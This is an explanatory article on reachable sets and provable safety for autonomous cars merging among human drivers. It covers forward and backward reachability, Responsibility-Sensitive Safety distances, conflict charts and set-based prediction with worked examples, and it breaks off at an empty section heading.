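# Reachable sets and provable safety for autonomous cars merging among human drivers

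## Merging among human drivers and what a reachable set is

Reachability analysis computes every state a moving system could get into, given its present state and the limits on how it can move. Engineers use it to check machines in surroundings they can't predict exactly, and have applied it to cars since 2007. Merging among human drivers is a hard case for an autonomous car because nobody knows what the drivers will do. The car's designers can, however, say how hard an ordinary car brakes, accelerates and turns. Reachable-set methods use those limits to allow the autonomous car only actions that can't lead to a collision as long as the other cars stay within them.

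### What happens at a merge

A car entering a motorway from an on-ramp first drives along an acceleration lane, a short lane beside the main road, and has to cross into the target lane before the acceleration lane ends. The merge point is where the car's path joins the target lane. The lead car is the one that will be directly ahead after the merge, the rear car is the one that will be directly behind, and the gap is the space between them. According to *Collision risk analysis in the merging area of interchanges* (2025), human drivers keep adjusting their speed to both cars. They accelerate into the gap if it is large enough and slow down to wait for another if it is not, but they cannot wait for long because the lane runs out. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, adds that merging is harder for an autonomous car because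 the other driver may or may not yield, and the car can only partly observe that driver's intentions.

Drivers do not merge at one fixed gap size. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) reports headways (the gap plus the length of the car ahead) from merges at three Dutch motorway sites, at speeds below 60 km/h. The mean headways were 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 metres, with standard deviations of 10.3, 12.8 and 18.2 metres, so at the first two sites the spread was nearly as large as the mean.

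Drivers settle the rest between themselves, partly by watching how the other reacts. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports an experiment in which nine pairs of people sat at linked screens and each person drove one of two cars towards a shared merge point. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, they could not see or hear each other, and neither had right of way. Every trial began on a collision course, and the pairs collided in 28 of 990 trials. At equal speed, a car that was due to arrive ahead almost always went first. When neither car had an advantage, the order was close to even, and the typical pair took longest to get off the collision course. Drivers held one acceleration for a while and changed it at a few distinct moments, rather than adjusting smoothly, so a driver's present acceleration can be a poor guide to the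 next few seconds. The participants were young and looked down on a simplified road, so the experiment cannot supply rates for a real motorway, but it shows that two people can work out an order using only each other's movement.

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024) describes a real case in which a merging car was ahead of a car on the motorway but much slower. The merging driver accelerated and the motorway driver slowed. Once it was clear who would go first, the motorway driver stopped slowing, while the merging driver kept accelerating to widen the gap. Each driver was both responding to the other and influencing what the other did next.

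### One prediction and all possible futures

An autonomous car can deal with such drivers by predicting what they will do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports a simulated on-ramp merge in which the approaching car does not yield. The planner (the software that chooses the autonomous car's path and speed) correctly infers this and delays the merge until the lane is safe.

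A predicted trajectory can show that a merge is safe only if the other drivers behave as predicted. Suppose a planner expects the rear car to hold 25 metres per second and finds a merge that leaves ten metres to spare. If the rear driver accelerates instead, the check does not show whether the merge is safe. Checking a thousand predictions would not prove safety either, because a driver can press a pedal at any moment and by any amount, so there are infinitely many possible futures. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, notes that simulation is the usual way to disprove safety, since one bad trajectory is enough, whereas a proof has to cover every possible trajectory.

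Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) built a safety controller for a full-size autonomous car. Their paper, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, adds practical objections to planners that work with probabilities. Such a planner does not enforce safety as a strict rule, and its model of human behaviour may represent rare, dangerous actions badly. Reasoning over the model also usually takes too long for the car to react when a human does something unexpected.

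Limits on a car's motion make it manageable to compute all its possible futures. Suppose a human-driven car is travelling at 25 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². Whatever the driver does with the pedals, the car will have covered between 21 and 26.5 metres after one second, 34 to 56 metres after two, and 39 to 88.5 metres after three. Two short calculations for each moment cover infinitely many ways of driving. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, who did much of the early work on cars, described the approach in Faszination Forschung's *Looking into the Future* (2022): "we look at everything that other road users could do".

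### Forward and backward reachable sets

The state of a car is the list of numbers that describes its motion at one instant, typically two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The control bound is the most acceleration, braking and steering that a car is assumed able or willing to use. The horizon is how far into the future the computation extends.

The forward reachable set contains all the states a car could be in after a given time, starting from where it is now and staying within its control bound. In the notation of Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, slightly simplified, it is

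R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, ẋ = f(x, u), u(s) ∈ U for 0 ≤ s ≤ t }

Here x is the car's state, u is the driver's pedal and steering input, U is the control bound, and f is the equations of motion. X₀ is a set rather than a single point because sensors measure the present state with some error. The ranges in the example above are forward reachable sets that keep only position along the lane. The occupancy set is the area of road the car could cover, found by adding the car's size to the positions in its reachable set. A planned merge passes the check if the autonomous car stays out of the other car's occupancy set at every moment up to the horizon.

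The backward reachable set starts from the collision and works back. It contains all states from which the worst actions of the other driver would force a collision whatever the autonomous car did. Let z describe both cars together, let C be the states in which they collide, and let T be the horizon. Then

B(T) = { z(0) : ∃ γ such that ∀ u_A, ∃ s ∈ [0, T] with z(s) ∈ C }

The line means that there is a strategy γ for the human-driven car such that, for every sequence of controls u_A the autonomous car might use, the two collide at some time s within the horizon, with both cars staying within their control bounds. A strategy is a rule that picks the human-driven car's action at each instant from what the autonomous car has done up to that instant. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, define the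 set this way and obtain it by solving a differential equation. Their definition gives the human-driven car a small advantage, because its action may depend on what the autonomous car is doing at the same instant. They chose this deliberately, because a set of unsafe states that is slightly wrong should be too large rather than too small.

An example from Mitchell shows a backward set with no opponent. A point moves right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at a speed of at most 1. A wall 4 units high is ahead of it. A point heading for the middle of the wall needs 2 units of time to clear the top or bottom edge, so it can't avoid the wall once it is less than 2 units away. A point heading for a spot nearer an edge can start to swerve later. The backward set is therefore the wall plus a triangle in front of it, 2 units deep. For a wall 8 units high, the triangle is 4 units deep.

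Forward and backward reachable sets treat the autonomous car's own reactions differently. Suppose the autonomous car is in the acceleration lane beside a human-driven car in the target lane, both at the same speed, and the horizon is three seconds. The forward set covers everywhere the human-driven car could go in that time, which is a fan along the target lane and, if the driver might swerve, across the acceleration lane as well. The autonomous car needs a path that misses this fan, and such a path may not exist. The check also assumes that the car will follow its path for the full three seconds, even if it sees the other car turning towards it. The backward set instead assumes that the autonomous car brakes or swerves away as soon as the human-driven car swerves, so many side-by-side positions are safe. The set contains only the positions in which the cars are so close, or closing so fast,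 that even an immediate response comes too late.

Leung and colleagues give this as their main reason for preferring backward sets, and *DualShield* (2026), a more recent planner for driving among humans, is based on the same argument. The difference comes from the order of the symbols in the formula. A situation passes a forward check only if a single plan stays safe whatever the other driver does, but it passes a backward check if the autonomous car has a safe response to each thing the driver might do. With the same bounds, model and horizon, any situation that passes the forward check also passes the backward one, but some situations pass only the backward check. Planners that use forward sets reduce the problem by keeping the horizon short and recomputing often.

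Mitchell proves that forward and backward computations both correctly determine whether the autonomous car is safe if its plan is fixed and the only unknown is how others behave. Mitchell also shows that if the question is whether the car has any safe course of action, the forward computation provides no information, and the backward one is reliable only if it covers every moment up to the horizon, not just the final one. Otherwise a state could count as safe even though the cars had passed through each other before the final moment.

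### The form of every guarantee

All the proofs in this field show that if the cars stay within the assumed bounds and the model of their motion is right, no collision will occur within the time horizon. Whether those assumptions hold on a given road has to be settled separately, by measurement and judgement.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) lists the conditions its safety guarantee depends on. The sensors must detect every relevant road user, though they may measure position and speed with a known error. The motion models must include all real behaviour that affects whether the autonomous car causes a crash. The bounds on noise, disturbances and driver actions must cover every value that occurs. If engineers instead choose bounds that hold with a stated probability, such as 99.999 percent, the guarantee is also only probabilistic.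 Other road users must obey the traffic rules until the autonomous car detects a violation, after which the computation drops the broken rule for that road user.

The last condition limits the guarantee to legal safety, meaning that the autonomous car causes no collision as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan do not think a stronger guarantee is possible in general, because a car stuck in a traffic jam, for example, cannot avoid being hit from behind.

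The control bounds matter just as much for backward sets. Leung and colleagues assume that the human-driven car has no more power, grip or steering in steady driving than the autonomous one, which they call a strong assumption. Under it, the human-driven car can never catch an autonomous car that starts far enough away, and the backward set stops growing as the horizon lengthens. Real cars differ, and if the human-driven car is more powerful, the set may grow without limit. The guarantee then holds only for the horizon the engineers chose.

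### Over-approximation and the cost of caution

Computers can find exact reachable sets only for a limited class of systems, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. Suppose a human-driven car can be anywhere between 34 and 56 metres ahead in two seconds, and a method computes a range of 32 to 58. A check against this larger range may reject a safe plan that passes at 57 metres, but it will never accept a dangerous one. A computed range of 36 to 54 could not prove a plan safe, because it leaves out positions the car can reach. A method is conservative if its only errors are to treat safe situations as unsafe.

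Some faster ways of computing a reachable set do not support a safety guarantee, because they may leave out positions that the car can reach. Das and Ornik, for example, start from a family of possible models of a car and pick the single model that reaches nearly as far as any in a chosen direction, such as towards the autonomous car. Computing its reachable set took 0.154 seconds on average, against 0.457 for a set that encloses the whole family. In the directions they report, the faster set fell up to 4.8 percent short of the enclosing one. The true limit lies between the two, so the faster set may be too small for a guarantee, though it may be good enough for choosing among plans.

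A cautious autonomous car refuses some merges that would have gone well, which is awkward when its lane is about to end. Althoff and Dolan show the mechanism with a car passing slowly between parked vehicles. A car can easily stray more than a metre from its planned path in a violent evasive manoeuvre, so a fixed margin that covered every manoeuvre would have to be wider than that. Yet even a margin of less than a metre makes the gap appear closed, and the car stays where it is although it could have passed safely. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* gives a rough idea of the effect on merging. In its simulated merges from an adjacent lane, a comparison planner that consistently overestimated risk completed 37.5 percent of merges, while the proposed planner completed 75 percent. The proposed planner relies on predictions and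 offers no proof, so these figures do not measure how much a reachable-set check would reduce completed merges.

The other drawback is unnecessary intervention, as when the safety system brakes hard for a rear car whose driver was about to yield. Leung and colleagues point out that many systems switch to an emergency manoeuvre whenever the car nears the edge of the backward set, and that the manoeuvre does not account for what the planner was doing. The planner may have been nudging the car slightly towards the other lane, which is one way a merging car shows its intention to the driver beside it.

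### Origins

The basic idea comes from control theory. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked how to steer a system into a chosen region when only the bounds on the disturbances are known. They treated Nature as an adversary that takes turns with the controller, rather than averaging over the disturbances, and worked backwards from the final time. They suggested applying the method to chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry, and noted its link to pursuit-evasion games, in which one player tries to catch another.

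Mitchell and colleagues took up that link in 2005, with a pursuer and an evader that both act continuously. Their example was a pair of aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The backward set stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. They also released a program that computes such sets quickly for systems with up to three state variables, and slowly for those with four or five.

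Work on cars followed in 2007, in two conference papers by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier published work that verified traffic situations while the car was driving. They argued that road situations vary too much for anyone to check them all in advance. They simulated a car pulling out around an obstacle while another approached in the opposite lane, and a laptop of the time needed 0.88 seconds to compute 3.2 seconds of traffic. Their second paper, *Online Verification of Cognitive Car Decisions*, assumes that the oncoming driver obeys the traffic rules. If the autonomous car sees that driver break them, the computation has to switch from what the rules permit to what is physically possible. In 2014 Althoff and Dolan ran the method on a real car, a Cadillac SRX belonging to Carnegie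 Mellon University, and verified a double lane change.

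## Checking a merge along one lane

The simplest reachable-set check ignores steering and treats each car as a point moving along its own lane. It needs only each car's distance from the merge point, its speed and a limit on its acceleration.

### Which cars could reach the merge point

A car that starts at speed v and accelerates steadily at a rate a covers, in t seconds, a distance of

d = v t + ½ a t²

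The first term is the distance covered at the present speed, and the second is the distance the acceleration adds. If a is the control bound, no driver can cover more than d, because no other use of the pedals would make the car faster at any moment. The forward reachable set along the lane is then the stretch from the car's present position to d metres ahead.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, turn this into a test for merges. They look for the shortest time t at which both of these hold:

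v_H t + ½ a_H t² ≥ D_H

v_A t + ½ a_A t² ≥ D_A

D is a car's distance from the merge point, and H and A stand for the human-driven and the autonomous car. The test flags the merge if this time lies within the horizon. Hickert and colleagues use a horizon of 5 to 8 seconds, because people in an earlier experiment needed that long to take over a car safely. They propose that a flag call in a remote human supervisor. They set no limit on speed, so a driver can break the bound only by accelerating harder than a_H. They take a_H from a standard model of how people follow other cars, and suggest that engineers could instead estimate it from data for a given road.

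Sideways motion can't break the bound on a straight road. The formula limits the length of the path the car drives, whatever its shape, and a car that weaves or changes lane spends part of that length moving across the road. Its progress towards the merge point can only be smaller. (On a bend, a driver who cuts the inside gains a little, but two metres on a curve of 300 metres radius is worth less than one percent.)

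The test can flag merges that are unlikely to end in a crash, partly because it does not check whether the two cars could be at the merge point at the same moment. For example, with a five-second horizon, it flags a merge when a human-driven car is 10 metres from the merge point at 30 m/s and the autonomous car is 100 metres away at 20 m/s. The human-driven car passes the merge point in a third of a second. The autonomous car needs at least 4.3 seconds to get there if it can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s², and by then the other car will normally be more than 100 metres past it.

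The test also flags most merges into busy traffic. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can accelerate at 1.5 m/s² could cover 169 metres in five seconds and 288 metres in eight. At a flow of 1,000 cars an hour, cars at that speed are only 108 metres apart on average.

### A merge worked through

Suppose the human-driven car is 120 metres from the merge point at 30 m/s, the autonomous car is 70 metres away at 20 m/s, and both can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². Solving the reach formula for time gives each car's earliest arrival:

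t = (√(v² + 2aD) − v) / a

This comes to 3.7 seconds for the human-driven car and 3.1 seconds for the autonomous one. Both could reach the merge point within five seconds, so the test flags the merge.

Now suppose the autonomous car accelerates as hard as it can and goes first. It reaches the merge point at 24.7 m/s. If the human driver has also been accelerating, the other car is now about 19 metres behind, travelling at 34.7 m/s and closing at 10 m/s. The autonomous car holds its speed from here. To lose a closing speed w within a gap g, the driver behind has to brake at

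b = w² / (2g)

which is 2.7 m/s², a firm but ordinary use of the brake. A driver who takes one second to react loses 10 of the 19 metres first and then has to brake at 5.8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

These figures still treat the cars as points. If the distances run from front bumper to front bumper and the autonomous car is 5 metres long, the real gap is under 14 metres, and the effect is large:

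| Gap when the autonomous car reaches the merge point | Braking needed at once | Braking needed after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7 m (cars as points) | 2.7 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² |
| 13.7 m (5-metre autonomous car) | 3.7 m/s² | 13.6 m/s² |

No ordinary car can brake at 13.6 m/s², so in that case the cars collide unless one of them steers away or the autonomous car speeds up.

The same merge is easy if the human driver holds 30 m/s. The human-driven car is then 26 metres behind and closing at 5.3 m/s, and braking at about 0.5 m/s² is enough, which its driver can manage by lifting off the accelerator. The outcome therefore depends on what the driver does in the three seconds before the merge. If the acceleration limit were 3 m/s², the human-driven car could be 11 metres behind and closing at almost 15 m/s, and its driver would then have to brake at 9.5 m/s² even with no reaction time and no allowance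 for the length of the car in front.

### Passing before or after the other car

A more exact test gives each car an arrival interval at the merge point, from the earliest time it could get there, accelerating as hard as possible, to the latest, braking as hard as possible. The autonomous car avoids the other car at the merge point if it passes before the other's earliest arrival or after its latest. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) states the same rule for urban merges and crossings, where vehicles from different directions do not collide as long as their time intervals do not overlap.

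The autonomous car cannot guarantee that it will pass the merge point after the other car. In the worked example, the human-driven car stops short of the merge point if its driver brakes harder than 3.75 m/s², which any car can do. The driver might stop for a queue ahead or to let the autonomous car in. Because the human-driven car might never arrive, there is no time by which it is certain to have passed, and the autonomous car runs out of acceleration lane as it waits.

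Restoring the guarantee requires a stronger assumption about the human driver. If the driver never brakes harder than 2 m/s², their car arrives no later than 4.75 seconds from now. The autonomous car can arrive just after that by braking at 2.2 m/s², but it then joins the motorway at about 9.5 m/s, which is a problem for the next driver behind it.

The autonomous car can stay safe without merging as long as it can stop before it enters the other lane. That option is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with proofs that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, count two cars on joining roads as safely apart in any of three situations:

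- The car without right of way could accelerate for its whole response time, then brake to a standstill, and still not enter the other road.
- One car is ahead, and if it braked as hard as possible the other could still stop behind it.
- The arrival intervals of the two cars do not overlap at any point that both might cross.

The stopping rule determines when the autonomous car must decide. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car in the example needs 58 metres to stop. At 70 metres it has 12 metres left, or about 0.6 seconds, before it must either start braking or rely on one of the other two conditions.

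### Conflict charts

Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering With Status and Intent Sharing*, draw this kind of reasoning as a map. They replace the merge point with a conflict zone, a fixed stretch of road that the two cars must not both occupy, even partly. The autonomous car can merge ahead, which means it has left the zone by the time the other car enters, or behind, which means the other car has left before it enters. For each of these, Wang and colleagues sort every combination of positions and speeds into three regions. Writing P for a successful merge ahead, u_H for the human driver's controls and u_A for the autonomous car's, the regions are:

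- conflict-free: ∀ u_H ∃ u_A such that P (the autonomous car can merge ahead whatever the driver does)
- conflict: ∀ u_H ∀ u_A, not P (it can't merge ahead whatever either of them does)
- uncertain: everything else (it depends on the driver)

Read literally, the first line lets the autonomous car choose its controls knowing everything the driver will do, which no real car could. This is harmless here because the car's best choice doesn't depend on what the driver does. Accelerating as hard as possible is always the best way to merge ahead, and braking as hard as possible is always the best way to merge behind.

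With both speeds fixed, the chart is a plane whose axes are the cars' distances from the zone. For merging ahead, the conflict-free region ends where the autonomous car only just clears the zone before the human driver arrives, with both cars accelerating fully. The conflict region begins where the autonomous car fails to clear the zone in time even if the human driver brakes fully.

In the earlier worked example, the zone is 15 metres long, cars are 5 metres long, and the human driver brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and never drops below 20 m/s. The human-driven car reaches the zone in 3.7 seconds at the earliest. The autonomous car can cover 83 metres in that time and needs 20 metres to get its full length through the zone. Merging ahead is therefore conflict-free if the autonomous car is less than 63 metres from the zone, uncertain between 63 and 109 metres (including at 70 metres), and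 a conflict beyond 109 metres.

Merging behind is conflict-free in this example because the other car will leave the zone within 6.4 seconds, and the autonomous car can stop on the ramp until then. This result depends on the other car's minimum speed. Wang and colleagues give the car on the main road limits that match reasonable motorway driving, and allow only the autonomous car to stop. Without a minimum speed, a driver braking at 4 m/s² could stop after 112 metres, just short of the zone, and merging behind would be uncertain.

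A merge can also be labelled conflict-free when the cars end up too close together. If the autonomous car starts 63 metres from the zone and both cars accelerate, it leaves the zone just as the other car enters. The other car is then 15 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s. If its driver takes a second to react, they have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision. The length of the zone is meant to represent a safe distance, but 15 metres is too short for cars at such different speeds.

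*Scalable Cooperative Maneuvering Using Conflict Analysis*, a later paper by Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), applies the method to a merge between two cars. The autonomous car must have a set distance to both the lead car and the rear car at some moment while it is inside a merge zone of limited length. Wang and colleagues prove that they can decide whether a gap is conflict-free by checking only the case where the lead car brakes and the rear car accelerates as hard as their limits allow, because anything else the two drivers do leaves more room. They also prove that the autonomous car can check a line of cars one gap at a time, so a longer queue adds only a little computation.

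In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with all three cars at about 25 m/s, the conflict region is empty if the road goes on forever, because the gap could always open eventually. When the car has to merge between 100 and 200 metres along the road, a conflict region appears, and it includes one starting position that was previously uncertain. They advise against merging into an uncertain gap as well.

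They tested the method in a simulation with five cars recorded on a motorway in Michigan. The autonomous car found no way into the first gap, but the other three gaps were conflict-free. It chose the one furthest ahead and reached the required distances after 5.2 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for the next gap back. The simulated cars broadcast the range of speeds and accelerations they intended to use over the coming seconds, which narrows the worst case considerably. The researchers took those ranges from the recordings, so the simulation could not show what happens when a driver goes outside the announced range.

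### The distance needed once the car is in the lane

After the merge, two cars in the same lane have to be a safe distance apart. To find that distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the worst case, in which the car in front brakes suddenly. Let v_r be the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a response time ρ to start braking, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most b_f.

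1. During the response time the car behind covers v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
2. While braking to a stop it covers another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r).
3. The car in front covers v_f² / (2b_f) before it stops.

The safe distance is what the car behind covers minus what the car in front covers:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The derivation compares the places where the cars stop, so it also has to rule out a collision on the way there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the car behind brakes less hard than the car in front. Once the two speeds are equal, the car in front is then always the slower one and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at the start or at the end.

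To keep a car safe for a whole journey, the proof also needs a rule for what to do when the gap falls below d_min, which makes the situation dangerous. From that moment, the car behind may accelerate at no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous episode begins at the safe distance, because the gap was safe just before, so by the definition of d_min it cannot end in a collision. No sequence of episodes can therefore lead to a collision either. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of RSS, states and verifies this same-direction rule as a formal theorem.

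Many emergency braking systems use time to collision instead, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, gives a case where this measure fails. If one car follows 5 metres behind another at 10 m/s and the car in front is doing 9.99 m/s, the time to collision is 500 seconds, yet the car behind has almost no chance of avoiding a crash if the one in front brakes hard. Likewise, matching the speed of the traffic does not by itself make a small gap safe for a merging car.

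A merging car has to apply the formula twice, once as the car behind the lead car and once as the car in front of the rear car. The table uses illustrative limits: every car can accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and might brake at up to 8 m/s², the autonomous car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, and the human driver responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder.

| Pair of cars | Speed behind | Speed in front | Safe distance |
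|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous car behind lead car | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 22 m |
| Rear car behind autonomous car | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 74 m |
| Rear car behind autonomous car | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 116 m |
| Rear car in the worked example | 34.7 m/s | 24.7 m/s | 161 m |

Most of the space has to be behind the autonomous car, because a human driver reacts more slowly and may brake more gently. At equal speeds, the whole gap must be about 100 metres, including the length of the autonomous car. In the worked example, the rear car was less than 19 metres away, while the formula gives a safe distance of 161 metres.

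The autonomous car can reduce the distance it needs behind it by limiting its own braking, which is b_f for the rear driver. If it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², that distance falls from 74 to 35 metres at equal speeds. However, the distance it needs to the lead car grows from 22 to 50 metres, so the total shrinks by only about 12 metres.

The formula also assumes that the rear driver will brake, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend. They reject the stricter rule that a car may only take a gap large enough for everyone else to carry on undisturbed, because in most societies a car that drove that way would block traffic. They argue that regulators should choose the parameters, which determine how much a car may expect of other drivers. A larger b_f allows for harder braking by the car in front but requires a longer distance. If b_f were infinite, a car would have to treat every car ahead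 as if it were standing still.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula itself. It can miss a collision that happens midway through braking, when the car behind brakes better than the car in front. Suppose a car at 35 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² is behind one at 25 m/s that can only brake at 4 m/s², and leave out the response time. The faster car needs 77 metres to stop and the slower one 78, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The faster car nevertheless closes 12.5 metres on the slower one before their speeds match, and at any smaller gap it hits it. This is outside the assumption in the original proof, but a fast car with good brakes coming up behind a slow merging lorry is an ordinary event on a motorway. The correction is to take the larger of d_min and

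(v_r − v_f)ρ + ½(a + b_f)ρ² + w² / (2(b_r − b_f))

where w is the closing speed at the end of the response time. It applies only if the car behind is still the faster one at that point and also has the better brakes.

Koopman and colleagues add that nobody knows the braking limits exactly. Worn tyres, hot brakes and wet roads weaken a car's own braking, while the car in front can stop faster than expected if it has better tyres or its driver presses the pedal harder. On a curved ramp, the grip a car uses for turning isn't available for stopping. A downhill slope also lengthens the stopping distance. They conclude that using one worst-case distance for all conditions, from an icy hill to a flat dry road, would produce a car that few people would want to use. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow classes and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the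 car has recognised the right class.

### Rebuilding the distance after another car cuts in

The car also has to keep the distances above while it changes lanes. *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Zahn and Althoff, 2017) defines the safe free space in a lane as the positions that are far enough behind the lead car and far enough ahead of the rear car. The autonomous car has to be inside the safe free space of every lane that any part of it occupies. The paper's safe distance has two cases, one of which covers a car behind with better brakes.

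They are stricter than RSS about the rear driver. They take their rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which does not specify when a driver must react to a merging car. They therefore assume that the rear driver reacts only when the lane change is complete, and may accelerate until then, up to a little over the speed limit. A rear car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² through a four-second lane change gains 12 metres and 6 m/s. With the limits in the table above, it would have to be 137 metres behind at the start instead of 74. Only 55 percent of the 556 human drivers' lane changes they examined passed, even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

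A car that keeps a safe distance can still lose it when another car moves into the gap. Under RSS, who has to act depends on which distance, lengthwise or sideways, became unsafe last. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so a driver who moves across and makes the sideways distance unsafe has to stop moving across. If that driver carries on, the other car must avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another. Its manoeuvre has to restore a safe distance within a set time, assuming the intruding car keeps its present acceleration.

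Pek and colleagues use a similar deadline. After a cut-in, the autonomous car has a time Δt to get back into the free space, and it looks for a way to brake that does this without a collision. A longer Δt allows gentler braking. For example, suppose a car at 20 m/s moves in 10 metres ahead of an autonomous car at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the autonomous car reacts in 0.3 seconds. The safe distance is then 21.6 metres. If the autonomous car brakes steadily at about 2.6 m/s² for two seconds while the other car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to about 5.3 metres, but the autonomous car has slowed to 19.7 m/s and the safe distance is now also about 5.3 metres. The shorter gap is safe because the autonomous car is no longer faster than the car ahead.

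Without such a deadline, the car would have to brake as hard as it could after every cut-in, which is dangerous for whoever is behind. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the Mobileye model, also notes that the braking RSS prescribes can be harsh for passengers and waste fuel. The deadline leaves a short period in which the car is not provably safe. If the intruding car in the example made an emergency stop straight after moving in, the autonomous car would hit it.

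Pek and colleagues tested the deadline in simulation with Δt set to two seconds, a reaction time of one second and braking of up to 8 m/s². They generated 100 million random lane changes, about 60 million of which passed their check, and then made one of the other cars misbehave in each, which made about 20 million unsafe. In 73.6 percent of those cases a car from a third lane moved into the gap, in 24.6 percent the rear car accelerated to close it, and in 1.8 percent the lead or rear car changed lane as well. The autonomous car avoided a collision every time, by braking and steering away in 99.9 percent of cases and by making an emergency stop in the rest. Because the misbehaviour was random, these results are weak evidence of how the car would handle a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard.

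If the lead car keeps braking while the rear car keeps accelerating, as can happen at the tail of a traffic jam, the autonomous car may be unable to avoid hitting one or being hit by the other. If it keeps its distance from the lead car and the rear car hits it, the rear driver is legally at fault. Pek and colleagues suggest also allowing the autonomous car to move to a speed halfway between those of the other two cars. This makes the impact from behind less severe but risks a collision with the lead car that would be the autonomous car's fault. They leave it to lawmakers to decide whether to allow this.

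## Predicting every place a human-driven car could be

Single-lane checks leave out steering. A driver in the target lane can swerve, change lane or cut the inside of a bend, so the autonomous car must also account for how far across the road the other car could get. Set-based prediction maps the occupancy set of every human-driven car for each moment up to the horizon.

In 2017, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff released SPOT (Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants), an open-source program for predicting every place a human-driven car could be. SPOT combines several simple models of a car, each of which allows everything a real car can do and some things a real car cannot do.

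### From a measured car to an occupancy set

The program starts from sensor measurements of each car's position, heading, speed and size, given as ranges to allow for sensor error. The simplest model treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. Tyres grip about equally well lengthwise and sideways, so one limit can cover braking, accelerating and steering. Koschi and Althoff use 8 m/s², which is roughly what tyres can deliver on a good, dry road.

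If the car starts at position p with velocity v, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle with

centre = p + v t

radius = ½ a t² = 4t² metres

The positions the car could reach after time t form a disc centred on where it would be if it kept its current speed and direction. Accelerating at up to a can shift the car from that centre by at most ½at², and a driver who accelerates at a in one constant direction shifts it by exactly that much, so ½at² is the disc's radius. With a = 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

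A motorway lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a car 2 metres wide in the middle of its lane has about 0.75 metres to spare on each side. Its reachable set touches the next lane after 0.43 seconds and covers the full width of that lane after just over one second.

Checking only at separate moments could miss a collision that happens in between, since a car at 25 m/s covers 12.5 metres in half a second. SPOT therefore computes one set for each time interval by wrapping a six-cornered polygon around the circles at the interval's start and end. For the interval from 2 to 2.5 seconds, the polygon for this car runs from 34 to 87.5 metres ahead of its current position. Longer intervals give larger polygons, which can overlap the autonomous car's plan even when no collision is possible. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (2016), Althoff and Magdici suggest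 starting with half-second intervals and halving any interval that shows an overlap.

The last step accounts for the car's size by extending the polygon by half the car's length at the front and back and half its width at the sides. Sensor error also enlarges the set. An error of 0.3 metres in position adds 0.3 metres throughout, while an error of 0.5 m/s in speed adds 1.5 metres at each end after three seconds.

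Adding half the car's width on each side is correct only if the car keeps pointing the same way. Koschi and Althoff (2020) made that assumption in earlier work but drop it in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*. A car 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide reaches 1 metre to each side of its centre when it points straight ahead, but up to 2.6 metres when it has turned. They prove that the heading can change by at most arcsin(at/v) in t seconds. At 25 m/s, that is 19 degrees after one second and 40 degrees after two.

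### Limits along the lane

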